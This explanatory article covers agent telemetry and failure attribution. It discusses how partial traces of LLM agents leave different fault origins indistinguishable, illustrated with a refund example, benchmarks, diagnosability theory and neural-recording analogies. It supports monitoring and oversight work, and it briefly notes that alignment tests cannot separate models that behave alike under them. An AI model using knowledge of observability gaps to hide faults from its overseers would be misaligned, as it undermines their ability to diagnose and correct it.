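# How incomplete agent telemetry can produce confident but wrong failure diagnoses

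## What agent telemetry records and what a diagnosis claims

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, choosing what to do next and using other software to do it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives as examples a model that emails a colleague and one that completes a financial transaction for its user. When an agent gets a task wrong, the person investigating usually did not watch it happen and relies on telemetry, the data the system emitted about itself as it ran. Telemetry is often incomplete, so an investigator can reach an explanation that fits every recorded fact but is false.

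### One run of an agent

A run is one attempt at one task. It starts with the developer's standing instructions to the model and the user's request. The program sends these to the model in a model call, and the model returns text, which may be an answer or a request to use a tool. Before the next call, the program may fetch documents from a search index, read notes that an earlier run saved (the agent's memory), or run the tool, which might query a database or move money. One agent can also hand the work to another agent that has its own instructions. Many systems end a run by checking the outcome against the task's requirements. The model works from the text that the program puts into each call, so information retrieved early in a run can affect a much later decision.

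For example, a customer asks an online shop for a refund on order A. The shop's support agent looks in its memory for the customer's return reference and gets an outdated one, R-1. It passes the case to a payments agent. The shop's order register resolves R-1 to order B, an older order by the same customer. The payments agent requests a refund on B, the refund tool works correctly, and the final check shows that the wrong order was refunded.

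The shop is imaginary, but *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) built from faults of this kind. In its runs, the task needs one record, but a valid reference to a different record enters early. Everything afterwards works as designed until the last check fails.

### Logs, metrics, traces and spans

A component emits telemetry only if it contains code to do so, called instrumentation. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for instrumentation and the data it produces, and its *Observability primer* defines the main kinds of telemetry. A log is a timestamped message, such as a record that a server received a request. Logs often lack context, including which user's request they belong to. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate, processor use, or requests per minute. A trace follows a single request through all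 the services that handle it. It consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a tool call.

According to OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, a span holds a name, start and finish times, a list of attributes, any timestamped events, its parent span's identifier, and links to causally related spans. Software can use the parent identifiers to assemble the spans into a tree. In the refund case, only a trace connects the memory lookup to the refund. A metric would at most count one more failed check, and a log might contain a line about a payment.

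Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which are still in development, a model-call span must include the type of operation and the provider. It should normally also include the model's name, its settings, the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out, and the reason the model stopped. A tool span includes the tool's name. System instructions, messages to and from the model, search queries, retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results are all optional. Because this content is bulky and often private, OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default. For production systems, it recommends storing them elsewhere and putting references on the spans. A developer who installs standard instrumentation and changes no settings therefore gets a record of a run's structure and timing, but hardly any of its text.

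If the shop had recorded everything, the trace of the refund run would look like this:

| Step | Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support agent (model call) | Instructions; request to refund order A | Look up the customer's return reference |
| 2 | Memory | Customer's account | R-1, saved months ago |
| 3 | Support agent (model call) | Request; R-1 | Hand the request and R-1 to the payments agent |
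| 4 | Order register | R-1 | Order B (the register lists R-2 for order A) |
| 5 | Payments agent (model call) | Instructions to match the order against the request; request; order B | Refund order B |
| 6 | Refund tool | Order B | Refund issued |
| 7 | Final check | Required: a refund on order A and no other | Found: a refund on order B. Failed |

An investigator can trace the refund backward. The tool refunded B because the payments agent requested B. The agent got B from the register, which had received R-1, and R-1 came from memory at step 2.

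### Four claims that sound alike

An investigator might make four different claims about a failure, and each needs different evidence. "The refund went to the wrong order" is only one of them, although it sounds like a diagnosis.

The weakest claim is that the run failed. Establishing this is called detection, and step 7 alone is enough to do it. A stronger claim is that the run failed in a particular way. Steps 6 and 7 together show a refund on the wrong order, but the investigator also needs the memory entry and the register to classify the failure as an outdated reference.

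The next claim, localization, is that the failure began at a certain step. The origin step is the one that introduced the fault, and symptoms are the later places where the fault shows. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define the final symptom as the mismatch visible at the step where the bad outcome first becomes observable, and warn that this step need not be the one at fault. In a worked case from *DeFA* (2026), a web-browsing agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, an assistant uses the table to compare two of the rankings and arrives at a count, which becomes the output at step 19, where the wrong answer surfaces. The chain starts at step 12, but the human label and *DeFA* both place the error at step 16.

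The last claim is that changing the step would have prevented the failure. No record of the actual run contains this, because it concerns a run that never took place. An investigator can argue for it from the trace or test it by replay, which means running the agent again from a saved point with one thing changed.

Success with one claim is weak evidence of success with the next. When Zhu and Pu gave five leading language models complete traces, all five scored at least 99.3 on F1 for detecting failures (F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms), but their accuracy in naming the origin step ranged from 33.8% to 97.2%. In ordinary talk, though, people move from one claim to another without noticing. "The refund tool refunded the wrong order" accurately describes step 6, but most listeners will hear it as a statement about where the fault lies.

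### Which step is responsible?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the research task of naming the agent and step responsible for a failure, along with a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, most of them assembled by an algorithm, each for a single question. Three experts read the logs and labelled each failure with one agent and one step. This took 84 hours in all, and each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. The best automated methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

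Methods have improved a good deal since. When given the correct answer to each task, the method in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) identified the right agent in 65% to 70% of the same cases and the right step in 45% to 47%. Without those answers, it identified the exact step 22% to 24% of the time on LongRCA, a newer collection whose traces average 156 steps.

All of these scores presuppose a definition of the responsible step, and researchers use two.

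Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. Write $\tau$ for the run, with $Z(\tau)=1$ if it failed and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeded. Suppose agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, let the later steps change accordingly, and call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the new run succeeds:

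$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{ and } \ Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0, \quad\text{otherwise } 0$$

A run may contain several decisive mistakes, and the earliest one counts as responsible:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step after which every continuation fails. Their outcome function runs the other way, with $\Omega=1$ for success and $\Omega=0$ for failure. Let $\tau_{\le t}$ be the run up to and including step $t$, let $C(\tau_{\le t})$ be the set of all feasible ways it could go on from there, and let $\oplus$ join a beginning to a continuation. Then

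$$t^*=\min\{\,t : \Omega(\tau_{\le t}\oplus\tau')=0 \ \text{ for every } \ \tau'\in C(\tau_{\le t})\,\}$$

The two definitions give different answers for the refund run. If the memory had returned R-2 at step 2, the register would have produced order A and the run would have succeeded. No earlier step contains an error, so step 2 is responsible under the first definition. But the run could still have succeeded after step 2, because the payments agent had the customer's request and instructions to compare it with the order. If the refund tool acts immediately on any request and the shop cannot reverse a refund, failure becomes inevitable at step 5, when the payments agent requests a refund on B. Step 5 is then responsible under the second definition.

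Chen and colleagues intend this result. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to catch it. They assign the failure to the verifier because its job was to catch such errors. The responsible step therefore depends on which component was supposed to check what. If the payments agent had received only the order number and no instruction to compare, and no other component had the job of checking the reference, the responsible step would be step 2 and the two definitions would agree.

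Both definitions are valid. Under the first, the step is where the fault entered. Under the second, it is the last safeguard that could have stopped the fault. A sensible team would want to repair both, but a diagnosis that names a step is ambiguous unless the investigator says which definition they used. Some methods mix the two. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) prompts a model to favour the earliest step when an error spreads through data, and also to favour the first point that blocks recovery over the earliest deviation. "Origin step" fits the first definition, and in the refund run it means step 2.

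In the first definition, Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this also repairs all the later mistakes, so correcting even a harmless early slip would appear to rescue the run. *ReCast* (2026) avoids this by having the system re-execute from the corrected step, but it limits the candidates to the model's own actions, so a memory lookup could not be the answer and the blame would have to fall on a nearby model call such as step 3. *HPFA* (2026) selects the earliest step at which some replacement could lead to success. That would arguably be step 1, since the support agent could have used the order number in the customer's message and skipped the memory lookup, even though looking the reference up was not a mistake.

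The labels are also less certain than the formulas suggest. The Who&When experts judged from the logs what a correction would have achieved, without re-running the systems. Their instructions were to pick the agent with the most serious mistake first and then a step by that agent, which differs slightly from the formula. They also had to choose one agent even where no agent had made an obvious mistake. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators complete traces, and the annotators still disagreed somewhat about where a failure began. Their agreement before any discussion was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

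### The same run with less recorded

Investigators frequently cannot see everything. The part of a run that they can see is their view of it. Here is the refund run again, after the shop has removed the prompts, the model's replies and the retrieved content:

| Step | Component | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support agent (model call) | Completed; 412 tokens in, 38 out |
| 2 | Memory | Completed |
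| 3 | Support agent (model call) | Completed; handed over to the payments agent |
| 4 | Order register | Completed |
| 5 | Payments agent (model call) | Completed; 530 tokens in, 25 out |
| 6 | Refund tool | Order B; refund issued |
| 7 | Final check | Required order A, found order B. Failed |

Nothing in this table is false, and it records more than OpenTelemetry's defaults would, since those also leave out tool arguments. But order B now first appears at step 6. The five earlier steps completed normally and the check fails right after step 6, so the refund call looks like the mistake. When Zhu and Pu cut their traces down to the generic fields that common standards cover, language models likewise blamed the downstream update in nearly every case.

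An engineer who accepts this diagnosis will work on the refund tool, perhaps adding a confirmation before each payment, and R-1 will stay in the memory. The next time the customer writes in, for instance to update a delivery address, the agent may well change the address on order B. Yet the engineer has no reason to suspect the memory in particular, because the second table would be the same if the support agent had misread the request, the register had held a bad entry, or the payments agent had typed the wrong order number.

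## When different causes leave the same record

The shortened refund table fits at least four histories, and only one of them starts with the outdated memory entry. A more careful investigator or a better language model with the same table would still have to guess among them, regardless of how they reasoned.

### The record as a function of the run

Write $a$ for the complete history of a run, including everything that nobody recorded, and $g(a)$ for the view of it that reaches the investigator. The function $g$ stands for the instrumentation and storage settings, which keep some fields and discard others. Every failed run also has an origin, $o(a)$. The trouble comes when two possible runs $a$ and $b$ satisfy

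$$g(a)=g(b)\quad\text{but}\quad o(a)\neq o(b)$$

Statisticians call such runs observationally equivalent. Any method of diagnosis takes the view as its input, so it gives the same answer for $a$ and $b$, and that answer must be wrong for at least one of them. If the method involves chance, as a language model's answers usually do, each possible answer has the same probability for $a$ as for $b$. An investigator who knows that memory entries go stale more often than registers break can make a better guess, but that knowledge doesn't show which run took place. An origin is identifiable only if no possible run with a different origin has the same view.

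Zhu and Pu deliberately built pairs like this in 108 matched groups. Each group contains two faulty runs with the same task, workflow and final symptom, but a different component introduced the wrong reference in each. They then blanked out the decision content, meaning what the agent chose at a step (here, a reference). This made the two inputs to the language model byte-for-byte identical in all 108 groups. All five models they tested scored zero at naming the origin step.

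The models could still sort some failures by type, with F1 scores between 40.0 and 88.1 averaged over the two fault types. A model could score about 40 by always naming the more common type, so the lowest scores are unimpressive, but the highest are well above that. A view can therefore contain good evidence about what kind of failure occurred even when it doesn't contain enough to determine the failure's origin.

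### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose that $n$ different origins could lie behind one view, all equally likely. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a rule names origin $i$ when it receives this view. The view is the same whichever origin is the true one, so $q_i$ doesn't depend on the truth, and the rule's chance of being right is

$$P(\text{correct})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\,q_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\le\frac{1}{n}$$

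The last step holds because the probabilities $q_i$ add up to at most 1 (less than 1 if the rule sometimes declines to answer). If the four histories behind the refund table are equally likely, no rule has more than a 25% chance of being right.

When the causes are not equally likely, the ceiling on accuracy is the largest of their probabilities $p_i$ instead of $1/n$. An investigator reaches it by always naming the most common cause. If nine in ten such failures start in the memory, an investigator who always blames the memory will be right nine times in ten. Anyone who takes that accuracy as proof that the traces are adequate will be misled, because the investigator has learned nothing from the individual trace about which candidate cause was at fault.

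Real performance can fall well below the ceiling. In a smaller test, Zhu and Pu made 25 faulty runs in sets of five. The runs in a set differed only in which component accepted evidence without reconciling it, so without decision content all five left the same record. Picking one of the five components at random would have been right 20% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin in 92% of the runs with complete traces and in none without the decision content, because it mostly named a downstream symptom that all five runs shared instead of one of the candidate components.

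Zhu and Pu count any single answer on an ambiguous view as unsupported, even if it happens to match the true origin. That seems right. The sound response is to abstain and say that the evidence does not determine a single cause, but models often name one anyway.

### Why more of the same data does not help

A more familiar kind of uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. If a tool fails at random, ten calls give a rough estimate of its failure rate, and a thousand calls give one about ten times as precise. Reducing this uncertainty can take many trials. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many are needed to certify which of several actions works best. When the best action's success rate was 0.40 above the next, 128 trials of each action were enough in 97.9% of cases. When the gap was 0.06, even 512 trials of each were enough in fewer than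 0.1% of cases. Still, enough trials will resolve this kind of uncertainty.

The same paper gives an example of a problem that no number of runs can solve. An agent has failed partway through a task, and a developer wants to know which recovery action to use, such as retrying the step or replacing the agent. The developer runs each action many times from the saved state but records only which action is ahead after each round. Xu and colleagues prove that, with two actions, these records follow the same distribution whether the success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

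To see why, let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be the results of the two actions in one round, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Now construct a second world in which the first action succeeds exactly when the second one failed in the original, and the second succeeds exactly when the first one failed:

$$Y_1'=1-Y_2,\qquad Y_2'=1-Y_1$$

The success rates in the new world are $1-0.8=0.2$ for the first action and $1-0.9=0.1$ for the second. Because $Y_1'-Y_2'=Y_1-Y_2$, each round changes the first action's lead by the same amount in both worlds, so the notes are identical. A million rounds would show beyond reasonable doubt that the first action is better, and by how much, but not whether it works 90% or 20% of the time. The developer could tell which by also recording the average success rate of the two actions, which is 0.85 in one world and 0.15 in the other.

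Agreement between repeated runs can even be mistaken for confirmation. Xu and colleagues had the model GPT-5.6 Luna attempt recovery from 12 saved failures using three actions. With one attempt per action, separate batches of runs agreed on the best action or actions 85.4% of the time. In every case of agreement, all three actions had failed in both batches, so they tied for best with no successes. The actions chosen this way succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts.

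A different kind of observation helps distinguish such causes. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026), an audit of how researchers test reasoning in language models, considers seven fixed strategies, only one of them correct, that all give the same results on the basic test. Adding four other kinds of observation, one after another, separates the strategies into two groups, then three, then five, and finally seven. Omitting any one of the four makes at least one wrong strategy indistinguishable from the correct one again. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of whether a model is aligned. More data from the same testing regime does not, by itself, distinguish models that behave alike under it.

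### The suspect nobody listed

Observational equivalence explains why a diagnosis can be wrong, but not why the investigator would be confident in it. Someone who knew about all four histories of the refund would presumably hedge. Investigators become confident when they haven't considered one of the possible causes.

Take an agent with three parts that can cause a certain symptom: a planner that decides what to do, a tool, and a memory service. The memory service is a blind spot, a component that takes part in the run but is missing from the trace. Suppose that before anyone looks at the failure, the chance that the fault lies in the planner is 0.2, in the tool 0.2 and in the memory service 0.6. A planner fault produces this symptom half the time, a tool fault one time in ten, and a memory fault half the time. Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by the chance of the symptom,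 and then to divide by the total, here 0.42:

| Suspect | Starting probability | Chance of symptom | Product | Correct result | Result without the memory service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 24% | 83% |
| Tool | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5% | 17% |
| Memory service | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 71% | Not considered |

An investigator who lists suspects only from the trace will leave out the memory service. Their total will be 0.12 instead of 0.42, and the planner's share will rise to 83%. Their arithmetic is correct, and the planner is five times as likely as the tool to be the cause. A check that compares only the components in the trace will therefore not reveal the omission.

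In general, let $p_i$ be the correct probability of a visible suspect given the evidence, and let $h$ be the combined probability of all the causes missing from the list. The investigator who omits them will report

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i}{1-h}$$

Here $h$, the hidden share after accounting for the symptom, is 0.71, so every visible cause looks 3.5 times as likely as it is. The share was 60% beforehand and rose because the symptom makes the tool a less likely cause. A hidden share of 10% would inflate each figure by only about a ninth, while 50% would double the figures and 90% would multiply them by ten.

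The symptom in this example is evidence only against a tool fault. A planner fault and a memory fault are equally likely to produce it, so observing it leaves the odds between them unchanged at three to one in favour of a memory fault. The investigator became confident that the planner was at fault by ruling out the tool, but that reasoning is reliable only if the list of possible causes is complete.

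More failures make this error worse. Suppose the same fault persists and the symptom appears in three separate runs, with the same chances each time. The investigator now puts the probability that the planner is at fault at 99.2%, when it should be 25%, because the investigator takes the three symptoms as strong evidence that the tool is not at fault.

Even a crude allowance for unlogged causes works surprisingly well. Suppose the investigator initially assigns a 30% probability to "something we don't log", splits the rest evenly between the planner and the tool, and assumes that the unlogged cause would produce the symptom half the time. After a single failure, the probability that the planner is at fault is 49%. That is still double the correct figure, but few engineers would rewrite a planner on roughly even odds. The allowance doesn't solve every problem with unrecorded components. One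 of them may also be a hidden common cause that affects two recorded components and makes them look directly linked.

### Diagnosability

Control engineers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed, and they worked out how to test a system for it in advance. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the work partly to heating and ventilation systems, which have few sensors and whose faulty parts are hard to reach. The engineers modelled such equipment as a discrete-event system, which moves from one state to another as events happen. Sensors record only some of these events, and faults are among those they miss.

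Meera Sampath and colleagues published the central definition in 1995. A fault is diagnosable if, within a bounded number of events after it happens, every possible run with the same observable record also contains the fault. In symbols, let $s$ be a run that ends with the fault $f$, let $t$ be what happens next, and let $P$ erase the unrecorded events from a run, so that $P$ plays the part of $g$. Then $f$ is diagnosable if there is a number $n$ such that, for every such $s$ and every continuation $t$ of at least $n$ events,

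$$P(\omega)=P(st)\ \Rightarrow\ \omega \text{ contains } f, \quad\text{for every possible run } \omega$$

The support agent from the refund example keeps a reference to a customer's latest order in its memory. When the customer places another order, the reference becomes outdated, but no log records this. From then on, each time the agent uses the reference, the register has to fetch the older order from an archive.

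| State | Situation | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry current, agent idle | Request (to 2), or entry goes out of date (to 3) |
| 2 | Entry current, request open | Reply (to 1) |
| 3 | Entry out of date, agent idle | Request (to 4) |
| 4 | Entry out of date, request open | Archive read (to 5) |
| 5 | Old order loaded | Reply (to 3) |

The fault is the move from state 1 to state 3. Suppose first that the shop logs only requests and replies. A healthy run alternates between states 1 and 2 and leaves the record "request, reply, request, reply". A faulty run goes to state 3 and then round through states 4 and 5, leaving the same record. The fault is not diagnosable because the two records remain identical however long the shop waits.

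If the shop also logs archive reads and nothing else changes, the next two events after the fault have to be a request and an archive read. No healthy run contains an archive read, so every run with that record contains the fault. The fault is now diagnosable, with $n=2$. Because the bound counts events rather than time, the entry could be out of date for months before the customer writes in.

Sampath and colleagues automated this check with what they called a diagnoser. After each recorded event, it lists every state the system might have just reached and notes whether the fault would have happened on the way there:

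| Record so far | Possible states if archive reads are not logged | Possible states if they are |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 2 (healthy) or 4 (faulty) | 2 (healthy) or 4 (faulty) |
| Request, reply | 1 (healthy) or 3 (faulty) | 1 (healthy) |
| Request, archive read | This record cannot occur | 5 (faulty) |

Without archive logs, the list alternates forever between the first two rows and always includes both a healthy and a faulty state. A healthy run and a faulty run can each repeat this loop, which engineers call an indeterminate cycle, indefinitely, so the fault is not diagnosable.

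The diagnoser can become very large because the number of possible lists may grow exponentially with the number of states. Lafortune and colleagues recount that two groups found a faster test in the early 2000s. It runs two copies of the machine side by side, forces them to agree on every recorded event, and looks for a pair of runs where only one contains the fault. In the shop's machine, the copies can continue together indefinitely if archive reads aren't logged. Once they are logged, the healthy copy gets stuck in state 2 because it has no archive read to match the one in the faulty copy. A version of this test in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) takes time proportional to the square of the machine's size.

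If the test finds that a fault is not diagnosable, no procedure can reliably diagnose it from the same observations. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that a working diagnoser exists if and only if the system is diagnosable. The proof uses the collision argument again. A diagnoser would have to raise an alarm on the faulty run but not on the healthy one, which is impossible because its input is the same for both.

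The choice of a single sensor can determine whether a system's failures can be diagnosed. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996), in *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*, modelled a heating system in which both the pump and a valve can fail. They used a relaxed definition of diagnosability, which requires a diagnosis only after a command that would exercise the faulty part, such as an order to open a valve that has stuck shut. With a pressure sensor on the pump and a flow sensor at the valve, the system did not meet this definition. Once the pump stops working there is no flow, whatever position the valve is in, so the pump's failure hides the valve's. The system met the definition when they replaced the flow sensor with one that reports the valve's position, which kept the number of sensors at two.

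Adding a single sensor may not improve diagnosis. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (Cassez and Tripakis, 2010) describes a small machine in which the fault shows only as event $a$ followed by event $b$. Recording either event alone is useless for diagnosis. A team that added a log of $a$, saw no benefit and removed it would be wrong to conclude that the log had no value, since diagnosis requires recording both events.

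These tests depend on assumptions that agents can easily violate. The standard theory assumes that the system never halts and never runs forever without a recorded event. An agent that crashes violates the first assumption, and one that loops inside an unlogged component violates the second. Kuize Zhang's *A remark on diagnosability verification* (2026) shows that a well-known 2011 test can give the wrong result on such systems, although it was claimed to need neither assumption. The paper also shows that adding a silent loop wherever the system can halt, so that it formally never stops, is not a safe fix because it sometimes changes whether the fault is diagnosable.

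The larger assumption is that the model includes everything the system can do. Suppose customers sometimes ask about an old order on purpose, and the register then reads the archive although the memory entry is current. The shop's machine now needs a healthy path that includes an archive read. The fault is no longer diagnosable, even with archive reads in the log, because a long series of them might only mean that the customer is asking about old orders. An engineer who forgot about these customers would have certified the logging as adequate, because the test can't account for a cause that the model omits.

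Nobody can list every possible output of a language model, as an engineer can with the positions of a valve, so a team can rarely certify an agent's telemetry in this way. Showing that a record does not settle the cause is much easier, because it takes only one feasible run that would leave the same record but in which the failure has a different origin. An investigator can often construct such a run in a few minutes by asking what else would have produced these spans.

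## What neuroscience found about partly recorded circuits

Neuroscientists routinely explain how a circuit works from recordings that leave out most of its cells. They want to know which neurons influence which, and how the circuit does its job, such as holding a number in memory. Anatomists can trace the physical connections, but tracing doesn't show how strong each one is, so researchers also infer the connections from recorded activity. They can record hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons at once, which is still a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits.

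Recording each cell more often means recording fewer cells. *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data* (Soudry, Keshri and colleagues, 2015) describes a microscope that can scan about 8,000 cells six times a second. Estimating the connections between cells takes at least 30 scans a second, and at that speed the microscope covers only a fifth as many cells.

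Researchers seldom know the true wiring of a living circuit, and Soudry and colleagues could cite only a few studies that had checked a method against some form of known answer. Many researchers therefore test their methods on simulated circuits. They choose the wiring, hide part of the activity, and see what wiring the method infers from the rest.

### A false connection between two neurons

Suppose a neuron $h$ drives neuron $a$ after one time step and neuron $b$ after two. Neither $a$ nor $b$ affects the other. The activity of $h$ is white noise, meaning a fresh random value at every step, with variance 1. Each of the other two neurons adds noise of its own, $e$ and $f$, with variance 0.25:

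$$a_t=h_{t-1}+e_t,\qquad b_t=h_{t-2}+f_t$$

A researcher records only $a$ and $b$ and runs a regression, which finds the multiple of $a$'s previous value that best predicts $b$. Both $a_{t-1}$ and $b_t$ contain $h_{t-2}$, so their covariance is 1, and the coefficient is

$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,a_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Var}(a_{t-1})}=\frac{1}{1+0.25}=0.8$$

The true effect of $a$ on $b$ is zero. With 10,000 samples the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

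$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45}{10{,}000\times 1.25}}=0.006$$

where 0.45 is the variance in $b$ that the regression leaves unexplained. The researcher would report a connection of 0.8, more than 130 standard errors from zero. A million samples would shrink the standard error to 0.0006 and leave the coefficient at 0.8.

The usual checks strengthen the false conclusion that $a$ drives $b$, even though $b$ would not respond if an experimenter forced $a$ to fire. The past of $a$ predicts $b$, while the past of $b$ doesn't predict $a$, so the influence seems to run from $a$ to $b$. Adding $b$'s own past to the regression doesn't change this result. The fitted equation explains 64% of the variance in $b$ and would explain as much in a new recording.

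Here $h$ is a hidden common cause. If the researcher also records $h$ accurately, its coefficient in the regression is 1, and the coefficient on $a$ drops to within 0.01 of zero. If the recording of $h$ has noise of variance 0.25, the coefficient on $a$ only falls to 0.44. If $a$ copied $h$ exactly, without noise of its own, even a perfect recording of $h$ would not separate their effects, because the regression would have two identical columns and could not determine a coefficient for each.

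### Recording different cells at different times

Soudry and colleagues showed the same error in a simulated network of 50 neurons. Sixteen of the neurons had no connections to one another, but many pairs of them received input from the same cells among the other 34. The simulation ran for 500 million time steps, so chance errors were negligible. When the method used data from only those 16 neurons, it inferred many connections among them that did not exist.

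Recording for longer can't remove this kind of error, because leaving out the shared input changes the value the estimate converges to. In the three-neuron example, that value changed from 0 to 0.8.

Soudry and colleagues then kept the number of observations the same but observed a random 16 of the 50 neurons at each step. This time the method recovered the wiring well, including the absence of connections among the original 16. They call the design "shotgun" recording, after shotgun sequencing, in which a genome is sequenced in fragments that are then assembled.

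The three-neuron example shows why this works. Nobody has to record $a$, $b$ and $h$ together. One session can cover $a$ and $b$, another $a$ and $h$, and another $h$ and $b$. Each pair yields a covariance, and at the relevant delays all three covariances equal 1. With the variances of $a$ and $h$, which are 1.25 and 1, they give two equations for the coefficient $\alpha$ on $a$ and the coefficient $\gamma$ on $h$:

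$$1.25\,\alpha+\gamma=1,\qquad \alpha+\gamma=1$$

The only solution is $\alpha=0$ and $\gamma=1$, which is the truth.

The method works only if the choice of which cells to record is uncorrelated with the cells' activity and the researcher records every pair of cells, at the same moment or one time step apart, for a long time. A microscope that moves steadily across the tissue doesn't meet the second condition, because it never records two distant cells together.

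The recording time this method needs rises with the number of neurons and with the inverse square of the fraction recorded, so halving the fraction quadruples the time. In a simulated network of 1,000 recorded neurons, the method detected 99.9% of excitatory connections of about median strength when every cell was recorded at once. It detected 34.9% when a fifth of the cells were recorded at a time, and 16.1% when a tenth were. Cells that no session covers can still bias the result. Soudry and colleagues included some of these in their larger simulations and found little effect, but they note that stronger hidden inputs might need explicit modelling.

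Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, pooled covariances across sessions in a similar way, using simulated networks of 8 to 30 neurons. With 12 neurons and a third of them visible per session, the raw estimate had an error of 0.592, worse than the roughly 0.54 expected by chance. Constraining the estimate with facts about the circuit, such as that no neuron connects to itself and no connection is negative, reduced the error to 0.307. With every neuron visible, the error was 0.094. Most of the gain came by the time half the neurons were visible, but networks this small are weak evidence of where that point would lie in a brain.

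### Mistaking a chain for a loop

Besides suggesting false connections, partial recording can mislead researchers about how a whole circuit works. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two simulated circuits of 500 neurons, both of which kept a running total of an input signal.

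One circuit was a line attractor, which holds a memory as a persistent pattern of activity. Each neuron's activity fades quickly on its own, but the circuit's connections feed that one pattern back into itself at almost full strength. The other circuit passed signals down a chain. It had no self-sustaining activity, so it held an input only while the signal was still travelling. Each link in the chain was a pattern spread over all 500 neurons, so a recording of any single neuron did not reveal the order of the links.

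Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model with five internal variables. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well. They then computed a score that earlier researchers had used to identify line attractors. If $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$ are the slowest and second-slowest rates of fading in the fitted model, expressed as durations, the score is

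$$\log_2(\hat\tau_1/\hat\tau_2)$$

A score above 1 counts as a line attractor. Both circuits scored above 6, so one pattern in the fitted model lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. In the real chain, every duration is the same, so its true score is 0.

The model's five variables were too few to form a chain that could carry a signal for the observed time. With so few parts, only a loop can produce a long memory. Choosing the simplest model that fits would have made the problem worse, because the usual selection rule would have picked at most two variables. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which supplies simulated data for testing such models, likewise warns that reproducing neural activity can be an unreliable sign that a model has the right dynamics.

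### Where the error comes from

To analyse the mistake exactly, Qian and colleagues turned to circuits driven only by random noise. They fitted a smaller network, consisting of just the recorded neurons, to an unlimited length of recording. The wiring that this procedure infers is

$$\hat A=PBSP^{\top}\left(PSP^{\top}+\rho I\right)^{-1}$$

Here $B$ is the true table of connection strengths among all $D$ neurons. $S$ is their covariance table, which shows how strongly each pair varies together in the long run. $P$ picks out the $d$ recorded neurons, and $P^{\top}$ is its transpose. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\rho$ sets how strongly the method favours weak connections. If $P$ picks out every neuron and $\rho$ shrinks to zero, the two copies of $S$ cancel and $\hat A=B$, so full recording gives the correct wiring in this setting.

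With some neurons missing, it helps to split the tables into recorded ($r$) and unrecorded ($u$) parts. For $\rho$ near zero, the formula becomes

$$\hat A=B_{rr}+B_{ru}\,S_{ur}\,S_{rr}^{-1}$$

The term $B_{rr}$ is the true wiring among the recorded neurons. The rest is error, equal to the influence of the hidden neurons on the recorded ones, $B_{ru}$, multiplied by the coefficients that predict hidden activity from recorded activity, $S_{ur}S_{rr}^{-1}$. In the three-neuron example, the true connection from $a$ to $b$ is 0, $h$ influences $b$ with strength 1, and $a$ predicts $h$ with a coefficient of 0.8, so the estimated connection is $0+1\times0.8=0.8$.

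Applying the formula to the simplest possible recording of a chain, its last neuron alone, shows how large the error can get:

| Neurons in the chain | True self-connection | Inferred self-connection | Inferred memory, relative to one neuron's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.96 | 25 |

The neuron's activity changes slowly because hundreds of upstream cells have smoothed its input. Those cells are missing from the recording, so the formula attributes the slowness to the neuron itself.

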